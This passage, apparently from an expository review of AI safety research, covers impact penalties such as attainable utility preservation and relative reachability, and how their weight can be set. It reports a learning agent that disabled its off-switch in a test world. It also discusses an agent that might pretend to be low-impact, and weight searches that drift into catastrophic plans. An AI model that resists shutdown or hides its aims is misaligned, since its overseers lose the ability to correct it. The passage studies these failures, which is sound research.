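For each trial, Turner and colleagues drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random. Each function gave every state an arbitrary number between 0 and 1 and used no information about crates, vases or people. The discount factor was 0.996 and λ was 0.67. The learning agent trained for 6,000 episodes, moving at random for the first 4,000, and the researchers averaged its performance over 50 trials.

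The learning agent compares the action with one step of waiting. The full version of AUP plans ahead with a perfect model of the world, and compares acting and then waiting with waiting throughout, up to the ninth step. The researchers also tested three variants of the full version, each with one design choice changed. Two use a different baseline, either the starting state or inaction since the start, and the third penalises only losses of ability. They compared AUP with relative reachability, which used an inaction baseline and a weight of 0.2. The table shows which agents reached the best possible outcome.

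| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learning agent with AUP | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
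| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The failures in Offset and Interference match what Krakovna and colleagues had found with the same two baselines. Every agent with a penalty passed Options and Damage, so those two worlds don't distinguish between the penalties.

The comparison is less favourable to attainable utility than the top row suggests. Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. If they are right, the experiments are evidence for those two design choices but don't show whether measuring goals is better than measuring states.

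### Why the learning agent disabled its off-switch

The agent penalised only for losses fails Correction, as relative reachability does, because avoiding shutdown is a gain in ability and neither penalty includes gains.

The learning agent also fails, even though it counts gains. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step that the agent stays on. If the agent disables the switch now, it can stay on forever, which is worth 250 points at a discount factor of 0.996. Waiting one step is worth 249 points, because Qᵢ measures what the agent would get if it did its best at the auxiliary goal from then on, and it could still disable the switch on the next step. The measured difference is only 1 point out of about 250, although the agent would shut down if it kept waiting.

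The full version avoids the mistake by comparing the two futures after the agent has waited for several more steps in each. The agent is still on at the end of one and off at the end of the other, so the difference is large. This comparison requires a model of what will happen, which the learning agent doesn't have.

### How many auxiliary goals are enough?

The method worked with 30 random goals, but the researchers found that five were enough. They took this as support for the claim that the ability to pursue one goal is correlated with the ability to pursue many others. Without this correlation, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random reward functions before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects".

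The worlds were tiny, though. Correction, for example, has only about 19 states, and a handful of random functions covers a small world much better than a large one. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) later used a single auxiliary reward in much larger worlds. If so few goals are enough, a designer can reuse the penalty for a new task without working out which auxiliary goals are relevant to it.

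### What the scaling leaves out

Attainable utility preservation divides PENALTY by SCALE so that the scaled impact stays the same if the designer doubles every auxiliary reward, which doubles both PENALTY and SCALE.

Adding a constant to an auxiliary reward does change the scaled impact. In a task that never ends, adding 1 point per step doesn't change what an agent pursuing that goal would do, but at a discount factor of 0.996 it raises every Q-value by 250. PENALTY stays the same because the additions cancel, while SCALE rises. In the crate example, SCALE goes from 30 to 530 and the scaled impact drops from 0.23 to about 0.013. Dividing by the penalty of a mild action avoids this, since the additions cancel there too. Turner and colleagues prove that with this kind of scaling, the auxiliary goals can be shifted or stretched without changing the agent's reward.

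The discount factor γ also changes the scale. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a point for every step the agent spends on a certain square. Compared with waiting, one step towards the square multiplies the attainable total by 1/γ, an increase of 0.4% when γ is 0.996 and 11% when γ is 0.9. At λ = 0.67, the total penalty for a walk of ten steps is about 0.03 when γ is 0.996 and 0.74 when γ is 0.9. In the experiments, the agent was indeed penalized heavily for moving around when the discount factor was low, and 0.996 was about the best value in Options.

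If the auxiliary rewards are never negative, an action can't take away more ability than the agent would have had by waiting, so losses alone never give a scaled impact above 1. Relative reachability has the same cap. Gains have no such limit, and if waiting would leave the agent nearly powerless, an action that keeps it running could have a scaled impact of 50. This scaling is therefore better suited to penalizing an agent for avoiding its off-switch than for breaking vases. With the paperclip unit, losing all ability counts as the equivalent number of paperclips instead. In the earlier example, with a unit of 0.00002 and a budget of 100, the weighted penalty could reach 500.

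### Why the agent stops finishing its task when λ is above 1

The most important omission for arbitrary goals is the size of the task reward. The jump at λ = 1 comes from the SCALE term. In four of the five worlds, finishing the task ends the episode, so every Qᵢ(s, a) for the final step is zero:

PENALTY = Σᵢ |0 − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅) = SCALE

The scaled impact of finishing is exactly 1 for any auxiliary goals and in any environment, so finishing is worth 1 − λ.

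Finishing is worth 1 − λ because the experimenters set the task reward to 1, so λ = 1 is not a natural upper limit for the weight. If finishing earned k points, it would be worth k − λ, and the agent would no longer finish when λ went above k. With a reward of 0.5, the default weight of 0.67 would already prevent it from finishing. With a reward of 50, which Krakovna and colleagues used in their Box world, finishing would be worth 49.33 at the default weight, and the penalty would be one-fiftieth as large relative to the reward as in the original experiment. Restoring the original behaviour would take a weight of 33.5.

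Turner and colleagues prove in an appendix that multiplying the task reward and the penalty weight λ by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged. So SCALE normalises the impact but not the task reward. A designer who moves the penalty to a new task can keep the auxiliary goals and the formula for SCALE, but can't assume that the same λ will work.

A designer who doubles every reward also has to double λ, despite having no more reason to distrust the reward than before. This fits awkwardly with the researchers' suggestion that λ loosely expresses how far the designer thinks the task reward might be wrong.

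The threshold also depends on how the task ends. In Options, reaching the goal square is harmless, but it ends the episode, so the agent loses all its auxiliary goals and incurs the largest penalty that any loss can have. Offset has no goal square, and the agent keeps acting after it saves the vase, so it doesn't lose all its auxiliary goals when it earns its point. The same weight can therefore have very different effects on two tasks that both have a reward of 1.

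A designer could also normalise the goal, such as by dividing the task reward by the highest total the agent could earn from the start. Rewards of 1 and 50 for the same square would then give the same behaviour. This restores the fixed range that Turner's 2018 version assumed, but it also restores that version's weakness, which is that goals with the same range can spread their points very differently.

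Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), drops SCALE for the larger worlds and averages the changes over the auxiliary goals. This makes the formula simpler, but whoever sets λ then has to account for the size of both the auxiliary rewards and the task reward.

### Using the agent's own goal

Turner suggested in 2018 that the agent's own goal might be the only auxiliary goal it needed. In 2020 he revisited the idea for very capable agents. He based his argument on his catastrophic convergence conjecture, that badly chosen goals tend to lead to catastrophe because agents seek power to achieve them. If so, a penalty on gaining power would prevent the catastrophes without any information about what people value.

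An agent's ability to achieve other goals is only a proxy for its power. Suppose the single auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. A very capable agent might find a way to become far better at its own goal without changing its measured ability to stay on, and the penalty would miss it. Turner and others listed a number of such tricks. Because agents seek power to get better at their own goals, Turner proposed penalising increases in that ability directly. The agent then can't get better at its own goal without changing the quantity being penalised, so this gap between proxy and target disappears.

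He then made three more changes. The original formula would penalise the agent for the reward it earns on the current step, so he removed that reward from the comparison and kept only what the agent could earn later. He dropped the penalty for losses, since an agent that passes up chances to do better at its own goal isn't dangerous in the way he was worried about. And he replaced SCALE with the amount the agent would lose by waiting one step. The result is

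R(s, a) − λ · max(V_act − V_wait, 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅))

V_act is the most reward the agent can expect to earn in future if it acts now, and V_wait is the most it can expect to earn in future if it waits one step. V_R(s) is the most it can expect from its present state, including any reward on the current step, and Q_R(s, ∅) is the same total if it waits on this step. The agent waits if doing so doesn't reduce that total.

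For example, suppose an agent can earn 10 points from here, or 9.5 if it waits a step first. One action earns nothing now but leaves all 10 points within reach. This improves the agent's prospects by 0.5 compared with waiting, and dividing by the 0.5 points that waiting loses gives a scaled penalty of 1. Another action earns 1 point now and leaves 9 for later. It doesn't improve the agent's prospects compared with waiting, so it has no penalty.

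Turner chose the new denominator because a very capable agent may be able to achieve nearly all its goals from almost any state, so no single action changes its prospects much. Dividing such small changes by a large number would make the penalty negligible. The loss from waiting one step is usually small too, so dividing by it keeps the penalty noticeable.

Turner tried the formula in Correction. The learning agent with random auxiliary goals had previously disabled its off-switch at every weight up to 1. With the new formula, it disabled it only at weights up to 0.125. This is an improvement, but it comes from one very small world, and Turner left open whether the formula would encourage moderate behaviour in richer ones.

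### Is the own-goal version still goal-agnostic?

This version meets the wider definition of compatibility, which requires only that one formula cover every goal, and it needs no auxiliary set. Adding a constant to every reward in a task that never ends doesn't affect it either, because the fraction's numerator and denominator are both differences.

Unlike the plain own-goal penalty, this penalty doesn't change when the designer doubles the rewards, because the numerator and denominator of the fraction both double. The same weight therefore becomes half as strict, as it does with SCALE.

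Delay causes a further problem. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for reaching a square n steps away, and nothing else in the world changes. With a discount factor of γ, the most it can earn from its present state is γⁿ⁻¹. One step forward raises that to γⁿ⁻², and waiting leaves it as it was. The scaled penalty for the step is

(γⁿ⁻² − γⁿ⁻¹) / (γⁿ⁻¹ − γⁿ) = 1/γ

which is very close to 1 for ordinary discount factors. So every step except the last has a penalty of about λ, and the last has none, because the agent collects its reward and has nothing more to look forward to. The whole walk has a penalty of about (n − 1)λ. If discounting is slight, a task of ten steps is worth starting only when λ is below about 0.11, and a task of a hundred steps only when λ is below about 0.01.

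The agent in this example is just walking towards its goal and gains no power in any ordinary sense. Turner had noticed the same thing in Correction, where the agent was penalized for following the best route before it reached the goal. An agent that earns a point every time it presses a button, without changing anything else, is not penalized, however heavily the penalty is weighted. When a reader objected that the formula discourages reasonable long-term planning, Turner agreed.

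Shah explained this kind of result more generally. A perfect planner in a predictable world already knows how much it will earn, so its expectations never change as it carries out its plan. Any measured gain in ability must then come from comparing the plan with something less sensible, such as waiting. For the agent on its ten-step walk, the formula doesn't distinguish between being more able than before and being more able than if it had wasted a step. Turner came to sympathise with the view that the own-goal version "isn't quite right in general", and thought there might be a better way to express doing a task without gaining the power to do it.

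The formula also doesn't penalize reward the agent receives on the current step. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if it's safe for the agent to pursue its goal one step at a time. The formula therefore doesn't deter harmful acts if the agent's goal rewards each one immediately, and it may prevent the agent from ever starting on a harmless goal that takes a hundred steps of preparation.

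## How can the weight on impact be set?

A designer who has chosen an impact measure still has to choose λ. Turner's paperclip unit makes the choice easier to understand, because the budget N is a number of paperclips, but the designer still has to decide whether N should be 10 or 10,000.

The obvious method is trial and error. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a designer who sets λ so high that the AI does nothing, then lowers it gradually until the AI does something that improves its score on the original goal. They didn't think this was especially safe, because we have little idea what the right weight is and so little idea how fast to approach it. A designer might lower the weight a million times while the AI does nothing, then on the next step skip the weights at which it would act safely and reach a dangerous one.

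### How fast to relax the penalty

In a hypothetical example, an agent has three options: doing nothing, with no reward and no impact; a useful plan, with a reward of 0.5 and an impact of 1; and a catastrophic plan, with a reward of 1 and an impact of 50.

| λ | Penalised score of the useful plan | Penalised score of the catastrophe | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.1 | −29 | Do nothing |
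| 0.3 | 0.2 | −14 | Useful plan |
| 0.015 | 0.485 | 0.25 | Useful plan |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.5 | Catastrophe |

The useful plan scores higher than inaction once λ falls below 0.5. The catastrophe scores higher than inaction only below 0.02, and higher than the useful plan only below about 0.0102, where its extra 0.5 of reward outweighs the penalty on its extra 49 units of impact.

If the designer starts with a weight of 1,000,000 and subtracts 1 after each trial, the agent does nothing for a million trials. Then the weight reaches 0, and the agent chooses the catastrophe.

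Halving the weight works much better. From the same starting point, the weight first drops below 0.5 at the 21st halving, and the agent chooses the useful plan after that halving and each of the next five. The upper end of the safe range is 49 times the lower end, so a designer who divides the weight by less than 49 each time can't skip over it. The best way to relax a penalty of unknown scale is therefore to divide the weight by a fixed factor at each step, though the designer still needs some idea of how wide the safe range is. There may be no safe range if Armstrong and Levinstein are right that even the news of an AI having acted could count as a large impact.

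### Who decides when to stop?

Turner proposed a similar search in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, in which designers raise N from a small value and stop as soon as the agent is useful. They would know the maximum impact at each stage, but they wouldn't know which new plans a larger N allowed until they tried it.

Turner also considered an agent with bad goals that might pretend to be low-impact. If the designers start with a small impact budget, the agent has only that budget to work with at first. He expected it to do its best within that budget instead of holding back to help a later version with a larger one, because the results of such cooperation would count towards its own impact.

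Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, objected that the scheme was, in Turner's paraphrase, "just asking to be abused by greedy (human) reasoning". If the people doing the search get something useful at N = 10, they will want to know what they could get at N = 20.

Turner agreed, saying he saw no robust, automatic way to find the lowest level of impact that was both workable and safe without bringing in human values. He still preferred raising N over using a formula with no adjustable number, under which nobody would know in advance how much impact the agent would accept. He also liked being able to do some experimenting while designing a safe AI.

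In the invented example, Demski's objection looks stronger than Turner's reply, because the agent follows the same plan at every weight in the safe range. A team that wants more than 0.5 points can halve the weight five more times and see no change. It might conclude that halving is harmless, but the sixth halving leads to the catastrophe. Turner's reply is a reason to prefer this search to the alternatives, but it doesn't help the team know when to stop. The team also needs an estimate of the weight at which catastrophic plans begin.

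### When a useful plan comes before a catastrophe

Turner, posting as TurnTrout, took up this problem in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (2020). He uses R = 1/λ, so raising R relaxes the penalty. In terms of λ, his basic result is that a plan with more reward and more impact than another scores higher when λ is below the extra reward divided by the extra impact.

He illustrates this with a choice of chores. Mowing a lawn pays $20 and takes an hour, while a newspaper route pays $45 and takes four hours. The route pays $11.25 an hour, but you should take it only if your time is worth less than about $8.33 an hour, because the three extra hours bring in only $25 more than mowing. In the same way, the useful plan in the invented example lowers the catastrophe's threshold from 0.02 to 0.0102, so an agent that failed to find that plan would choose the catastrophe sooner.

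As with any useful and harmful plan, a safe weight exists only if the useful one gives more reward per unit of impact. In the example the catastrophe has 50 times the impact for only twice the reward. If the useful plan has reward u₁ and impact d₁, and the catastrophe has reward u₂ and impact d₂, the width of the safe range, meaning its highest weight divided by its lowest, is

(d₂/d₁ − 1) × u₁/(u₂ − u₁)

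which gives 49 × 0.5/0.5 = 49.

A capable agent has more plans than anyone could list, so Turner looked for a condition that needs only four numbers: the smallest impact of any catastrophe, the largest impact of any reasonable plan, and the lowest and highest rewards among the reasonable plans. He assumes that rewards run from 0 to 1, and ignores any plan that gets less reward than another without having a lower impact, since the agent would never choose it.

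Call the two impacts I_cat and I_sat, and the two rewards u_low and u_high. Once λ is below (u_high − u_low)/I_sat, the best reasonable plan beats every plan that earns less than u_low. As long as λ is above 1/I_cat, a catastrophe's penalty is greater than the whole range of the reward, so the agent prefers to do nothing. Dividing the first weight by the second gives a safe range at least this wide:

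(I_cat/I_sat) × (u_high − u_low)

In Turner's example, every catastrophe has at least 10 times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by 0.3 in reward. The range of weights therefore spans a factor of at least 3. If the designer also knows that the worst reasonable plan earns 0.4, this lower bound rises to 9 × 0.3/0.6 = 4.5, because a catastrophe now has to beat a reasonable plan instead of inaction.

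The designer doesn't need to know how much the goal overvalues a catastrophe, since the calculation assumes the maximum reward of 1. The designer can also use the same numbers to choose a starting weight. If reasonable plans have an impact of at most 5, for example, any weight just below 0.3/5 = 0.06 will do. This partly answers Demski, because a team that starts with a satisfactory plan has less reason to keep searching. The estimates would still be informal, as Turner acknowledges, but he thought they would at least be informal reasoning "about the right thing".

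### What can go wrong with the estimate

The condition uses the impact that the agent measures, which may be too low. If the measure gives the catastrophe in the invented example an impact of 5 instead of 50, the safe weights run only from 0.125 to 0.5. If it gives 2, the range disappears. If it gives 1.5, the agent goes straight from doing nothing to the catastrophe when λ falls below about 0.67, however small the designer's steps are. Even then, a limit on impact of at least 1 but below 1.5 would still allow the useful plan and rule out the catastrophe.

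Donald Hobson, a reader of Turner's post, preferred a limit for a related reason. He imagined a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which an agent with a weighted penalty would choose at any ordinary weight. Turner replied that utility is always between 0 and 1 and that a penalty is fine if his condition holds, but he granted that the condition is simpler for a limit, where only the ratio of impacts matters. In the invented example, the agent chooses the useful plan under any limit from 1 to just below 50, whatever the rewards are.

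When the designer uses a weight, the ratio of impacts they need depends on the goal. If the useful plan earned 0.1 instead of 0.5, the safe range would span a factor of only about 5.4, and if it earned 0.02, there would be no safe range.

In the earlier paperclip example, the agent's score is the fraction it has completed of a million paperclips. A useful batch of 100 scores 0.0001, and a catastrophe that makes the full million scores 1. A weight can make the agent stop at the batch only if the catastrophe has more than 10,000 times the batch's impact. If impact is proportional to the number of paperclips, the ratio is exactly 10,000, so no weight works. The same impact measure can therefore meet this condition for one goal and fail it for another, and a designer who sets the weight before knowing the goal can't check whether it is met.

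The safe range for the weight also depends on the units of the impact measure. In an exercise by Turner, a team has proved that its safe range spans a factor of 2, and it plans to start at R = 1 and increase R modestly. The plan is flawed because the proof gives the range's width but not its position, so nobody has shown that R = 1 is safe. If the measure gave the two plans in the invented example impacts of 0.001 and 0.05, the ratio would still be 50, but the safe weights would run from about 10.2 to 500. An agent that started at λ = 1 would choose the catastrophe on the first trial.

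Turner suggests starting with R equal to the impact of making one paperclip and raising it by that same amount each time. The first increase doubles R, and each later one is proportionally smaller. So if the starting point is strict enough, this search can't skip a range of R values that spans more than a factor of 2.

### Adjusting the weight from feedback

Both of these procedures aim to find a good weight and then hold it constant. Another option is to keep changing the weight in response to the harm the agent causes.

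*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) presents a general method for doing this. It builds on conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods for measuring how uncertain a model's predictions are. The paper applies the idea to decisions, so that an agent can keep its average loss near a chosen target even if its predictions are poor.

In one simulation, a robot crosses a busy area where people move as real pedestrians did in drone videos. The robot tries to get close to its destination while keeping away from where it predicts people will be, and λ is the weight on keeping away. After each step, the robot observes where people really are, and the method adjusts λ to keep the robot's average distance from the nearest person at two metres or more. When λ changed too slowly, the robot collided with people.

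Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, combined this method with a penalty modelled on attainable utility preservation. Their penalty adds up how far an action's scores on various criteria differ from those of a cautious baseline action. They left out SCALE because the method already adjusts λ.

After each action, the agent receives a loss between 0 and 1 for any harm it did. The new weight is

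λ + η(loss − α)

Here α is the target average loss, and η controls how quickly the weight λ changes. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, a harmless action lowers λ by 0.01 and an action with a loss of 1 raises it by 0.09, so λ holds steady when one action in ten is harmful.

### Why the average loss stays near the target

After T actions, the changes in the weight add up to η times the difference between the total loss and αT. Writing λ₀ for the first weight and λ_T for the weight after T actions, this means that

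average loss = α + (λ_T − λ₀)/(ηT)

The average can stay well above α only if λ keeps growing. But at some weight, which Overman and Bayati write as λ̄, no action's extra reward is worth its penalty in any situation. The agent then always takes the baseline action, which they assume has no loss, so λ starts to fall. It can overshoot λ̄ by at most one step, which gives the bound

average loss ≤ α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1]/T

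For example, with λ̄ = 2, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the last term is 21/T. It allows an excess of 21 percentage points after 100 actions, but only 0.21 percentage points after 10,000. If the agent starts at λ₀ = λ̄ instead, the term is 1/T, so starting strict helps here too.

The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary has chosen, but only if some weight makes the agent safe. Lekeufack and colleagues call this condition "eventually safe" and allow the weight a few steps to take effect, since even a very cautious robot can't always change course at once.

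This method is particularly useful for arbitrary goals because the designer sets a rate of harm instead of an exchange rate between reward and impact. Doubling every reward makes a fixed λ half as strict. Under the feedback rule, λ̄ doubles and the weight rises until the average loss is back near α. The target therefore means the same thing for every goal to which the bound applies. However, each new goal may need a new adjustment period, during which the agent can cause extra harm.

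The method can't make up for a poor impact measure. Suppose a harmful action gains the agent 1 point and has a measured impact of only 0.001. The weight has to reach 1,000 before the agent gives up the action, and by then the penalty will probably have ruled out many useful actions. The goal must also limit how much the agent can gain from an action, or there may be no weight at which the agent is always safe.

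### Results in text games

Overman and Bayati tested their method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based adventure games with labels for 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as stealing and betrayal. The agent usually has about five options at each step. The baseline action is the option with the fewest violations, and the loss counts only violations beyond that minimum, so the agent isn't penalised for violations it couldn't avoid.

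The table gives average results for *Hero of Kendrickstone*, one of the games, over ten runs of 100 steps. The weight started at 0, and η was 0.1.

| Agent | Violation rate | Highest weight reached | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the baseline action | 0.0% | – | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 0.82 | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 0.57 | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 0.49 | 55.5 |
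| No penalty | 21.5% | – | 54.0 |

With a 10% target, the agent committed about half as many violations as the unpenalised agent and earned 49.0 points instead of 54.0. Those scores have margins of about 8 points either way, so even this small loss is uncertain. With a 15% target, the agent lost no reward. Overman and Bayati suggest that ethical behaviour often goes with high scores in this game, which makes it a fairly easy test of the trade-off.

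The agent missed the 5% target. Overman and Bayati think 100 steps were too few for the last term of the bound to shrink enough. The weight also started at its most permissive value, so the agent had to commit some violations before the penalty had any effect.

### Who labels the losses?

The feedback rule works only if the agent can find out how much harm it has done. This is easy for the robot among pedestrians, because it can see where people went. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024) applies the same theory to controlling several agents, where the agent also observes the truth after a delay and uses it to calculate its loss.

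Deciding whether an action was a betrayal is harder because it takes a value judgement. The penalty may be value-agnostic, but the weight now depends on what people consider harmful. In the MACHIAVELLI test, a language model counted violations using the benchmark's categories. The researchers also needed counts for every option to pick the baseline. A designer who had reliable counts before the agent acted could ban the worse options instead. The test is therefore good evidence that the rule can bring violations close to a target, but weaker evidence that the rule would be useful where people learn of harm only afterwards.

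Overman and Bayati show that delayed labels and random errors add only terms that shrink over time. A consistent bias is more serious. If the judge misses half of all violations, the rule can hold the recorded violation rate at 10% while the true rate is 20%.

The designer also has to accept some harm. The rule relaxes the penalty whenever the recorded loss is below α, so the limit of safe behaviour is found by crossing it. Demski's worry about greed also applies to the choice of α, but a team that raises α at least has to state how much harm it will accept.

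### Why feedback is a poor guard against catastrophes

Accepting a rate of harm makes sense for petty theft in a game, but not for a disaster that can happen only once. Suppose the agent from the invented example faces the same three options at every step, and only the catastrophe causes a loss, which is 1. If λ starts at 1, with η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, each harmless action lowers λ by 0.01. The agent does nothing for about 50 steps, then follows the useful plan for nearly 50 more. At the hundredth step λ is 0.01, and the agent chooses the catastrophe. The average loss over the hundred steps is 1%, which is below the 10% target.

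A target of one in a million only postpones the catastrophe until the agent has taken about ten million actions. With a target of zero, the weight never falls, so the agent never does anything unless the designer has found a good starting weight some other way. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and recommend separate monitoring of individual actions for those.

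Calibrating the weight in a simulator would avoid learning from real disasters. Lekeufack and colleagues describe a version of their method for this. The designer tries different weights on n test cases and picks the least strict one whose average loss is at most

α − (1 − α)/n

With a target of 5% and 100 test cases, the average loss in the tests must be at most 4.05%. The expected loss on the next case is then at most 5%, if that case comes from the same source as the tests and a stricter weight never increases the loss. The first condition may not hold when an agent has a new goal.

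For rare events, the number of tests becomes the main obstacle. The formula gives a negative number unless n is at least (1 − α)/α, and an average loss can't be negative. To keep the risk of catastrophe to one in a million, a designer therefore needs at least 999,999 test cases, even if the agent causes no catastrophes in them.

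## Can the trade-off be derived instead of chosen?

Overman and Bayati's feedback rule finds λ by letting the agent do some harm. The designer could instead derive λ in advance from a model of their own uncertainty about the goal.

Turner and colleagues remark that λ loosely expresses how far the designer thinks the task reward might be wrong. This suggests such a model, but λ can't be derived from it without a way to turn that belief into a number. A designer who sees a 20% chance that the reward is wrong still can't tell whether λ should be 0.2 or 20. Some errors also matter more than others. If the agent paints a wall blue and the owner wanted it green, the agent can repaint it, but if the agent knocks down a wall the owner wanted left standing, the correction comes too late. A derivation needs to include what the true goal might be, when the agent will learn it, and what the agent will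 still be able to do by then.

### The agent's next task

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from a reason why side effects matter, which is that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. An agent that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it. They model this as a current task followed by one unknown task, with no reset in between. On top of the current task's reward, the agent gets an auxiliary reward for keeping possible next tasks achievable:

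λ · m(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

Each possible task is to reach one particular state, which earns 1 point. F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i, and Krakovna and colleagues make every state equally likely as the next goal. Vᵢ(s) is the most the agent can expect to earn on task i from state s. A goal n steps away is worth γⁿ, as in relative reachability. The multiplier m(s) is 1 in a state that ends the current task and 1 − γ in any other state.

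The factor 1 − γ comes from the model, in which Krakovna and colleagues read a discount factor of 0.99 as a 1% chance, at each step, that the current task stops and the next one begins. In an ordinary state, the agent therefore counts the next task at 1% of its value. After discounting, these multipliers add up to exactly 1 over a task of any length, so the next task gets the same total weight however long the current one lasts.

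The model determines how the weight on the next task is spread over time but not the size of that weight, λ, which measures how much the next task matters compared with the current one. If a point on either task mattered equally, λ would be 1. Suppose a tenth of the possible next tasks need the vase and the agent could do any of them almost at once. Breaking the vase at the start then loses about 0.1λ in total. In the earlier example the shortcut past the vase saves 2 points, so the agent breaks it at λ = 1 and spares it only when λ is above 20. Krakovna and colleagues chose λ by trial and error, testing eight values between 0.3 and 1,000 and taking the highest one that still let the agent complete its task.

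### How a baseline removes interference

An agent with this reward also has a reason to protect future tasks from other people, the same kind of interference that earlier agents showed with the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues define an agent as having an incentive to interfere if, without the task reward, it would still do better by departing from its default behaviour.

The paper's smallest example has two states, which we can think of as sushi on the belt and sushi eaten. The first state turns permanently into the second unless the agent acts to keep the sushi on the belt. Suppose γ is 0.99, λ is 1, and the two states are equally likely to be the next goal. From the first step onwards, the auxiliary reward adds up to 0.495 if the agent does nothing, because it can reach only the "eaten" goal. If it keeps the sushi on the belt, it can still reach both goals, and the sum is about 0.985. The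 agent therefore interferes, and it would do so unless the "eaten" goal were at least 100 times as likely as the other.

To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. The real agent earns the future reward only on tasks that both of them complete, and it has to wait for the slower one. In a predictable world, each task is then worth

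min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′))

where s′ is the reference agent's state. The reference agent has no sushi left, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it.

With this change, the auxiliary reward gives the same incentives as relative reachability in a predictable world. This equivalence provides a rationale, two years later, for relative reachability, which its inventors now describe as somewhat ad hoc.

The rationale is incomplete, though, because the two-task model doesn't imply the baseline. If somebody might want the sushi later, saving it raises the expected reward on the next task. The baseline comes from a separate judgement that the agent should not interfere with such events.

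It is also hard to apply when the world is unpredictable. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere when the person would break the vase, and should not break it itself when the person wouldn't. To do both, it has to know what would have happened this time, and they don't know how to give it that knowledge outside a simulator. Their proof that the baseline prevents interference covers only predictable worlds.

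### Results with a tuned weight

The experiments used the Sushi and Box worlds, a world with a vase on the shortest path, and two versions of the puzzle game Sokoban. In the Sokoban worlds, the agent collects coins and can reach them faster by pushing boxes into places where they get stuck. For comparison, some agents received a reversibility reward for being able to return to the starting state. The table gives the average number of interferences per episode in Sushi and the average number of side effects per episode in the other worlds. The "network" agents used a neural network to estimate how achievable each future task was, instead of calculating it exactly.

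| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Sokoban, 2 boxes | Sokoban, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

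The reversibility reward fails in Box for the same reason as the earlier reset penalty, and in Sokoban because a collected coin disappears permanently. The exact method ran out of memory in the largest world, and the network version still caused about one side effect per episode there. These results are good evidence for the baseline, and for protecting many future tasks instead of just the starting state. Because the researchers searched for a suitable λ for each agent, the results provide no evidence that the weight can be derived.

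### Learning the true goal later

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, also derive the weight. They use an assistance game, a model in which a human and an AI agent share one reward function that only the human knows. In their version, the human reveals the true reward function at some later step, and until then the agent has only a probability distribution over possible reward functions. They give the example of a driver without a passenger, who does well to wait near many likely passengers.

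Suppose the agent learns the true reward at step t. Its expected score is the expected value of

R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R̄(sₜ₋₁) + γᵗV̄(sₜ)

Here R̄(s) is the reward for being in state s, averaged over the possible goals, and it serves as the stand-in reward. V̄(s) is the average, over the same goals, of the best total the agent could get from s once it knew which goal was the true one. The formula splits in two because the agent's knowledge changes at step t. Before then it can't tell the goals apart, so a state is worth its average reward. Afterwards it pursues the revealed goal as well as it can, so all that matters is how much the state it has reached still allows. (The paper's theorem states the second part in terms of "POWER", a rescaled version of V̄ that leaves out the current step.)

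If the human has the same chance p of revealing the goal at every step, the agent does best by maximising

R̄(s) − p/(1 − p) · [V̄(s′) − V̄(s)]

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ, where V̄(s′) is an average over the states that a baseline policy would have reached by then. This has the form of a penalised reward with λ = p/(1 − p). At each step the agent has a chance p of learning the goal, at which point V̄ becomes what counts, and a chance 1 − p of carrying on with R̄. Dividing through by 1 − p leaves R̄ with a weight of 1.

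A designer who knows only that the wait will average n steps should set p = 1/n. Turner and colleagues reason that assuming a constant chance per step adds the least information beyond that average. The weight λ is then 1/(n − 1), or 1/9 for an average wait of 10 steps.

### A small case with two actions

In an invented example, a workshop robot can take an old machine apart but can't put it back together. There is a 60% chance that the owner wants the parts, in which case every step with the machine in pieces earns 1 point. Otherwise the owner wants the machine, and every step with it whole earns 1 point. The discount factor is 0.99.

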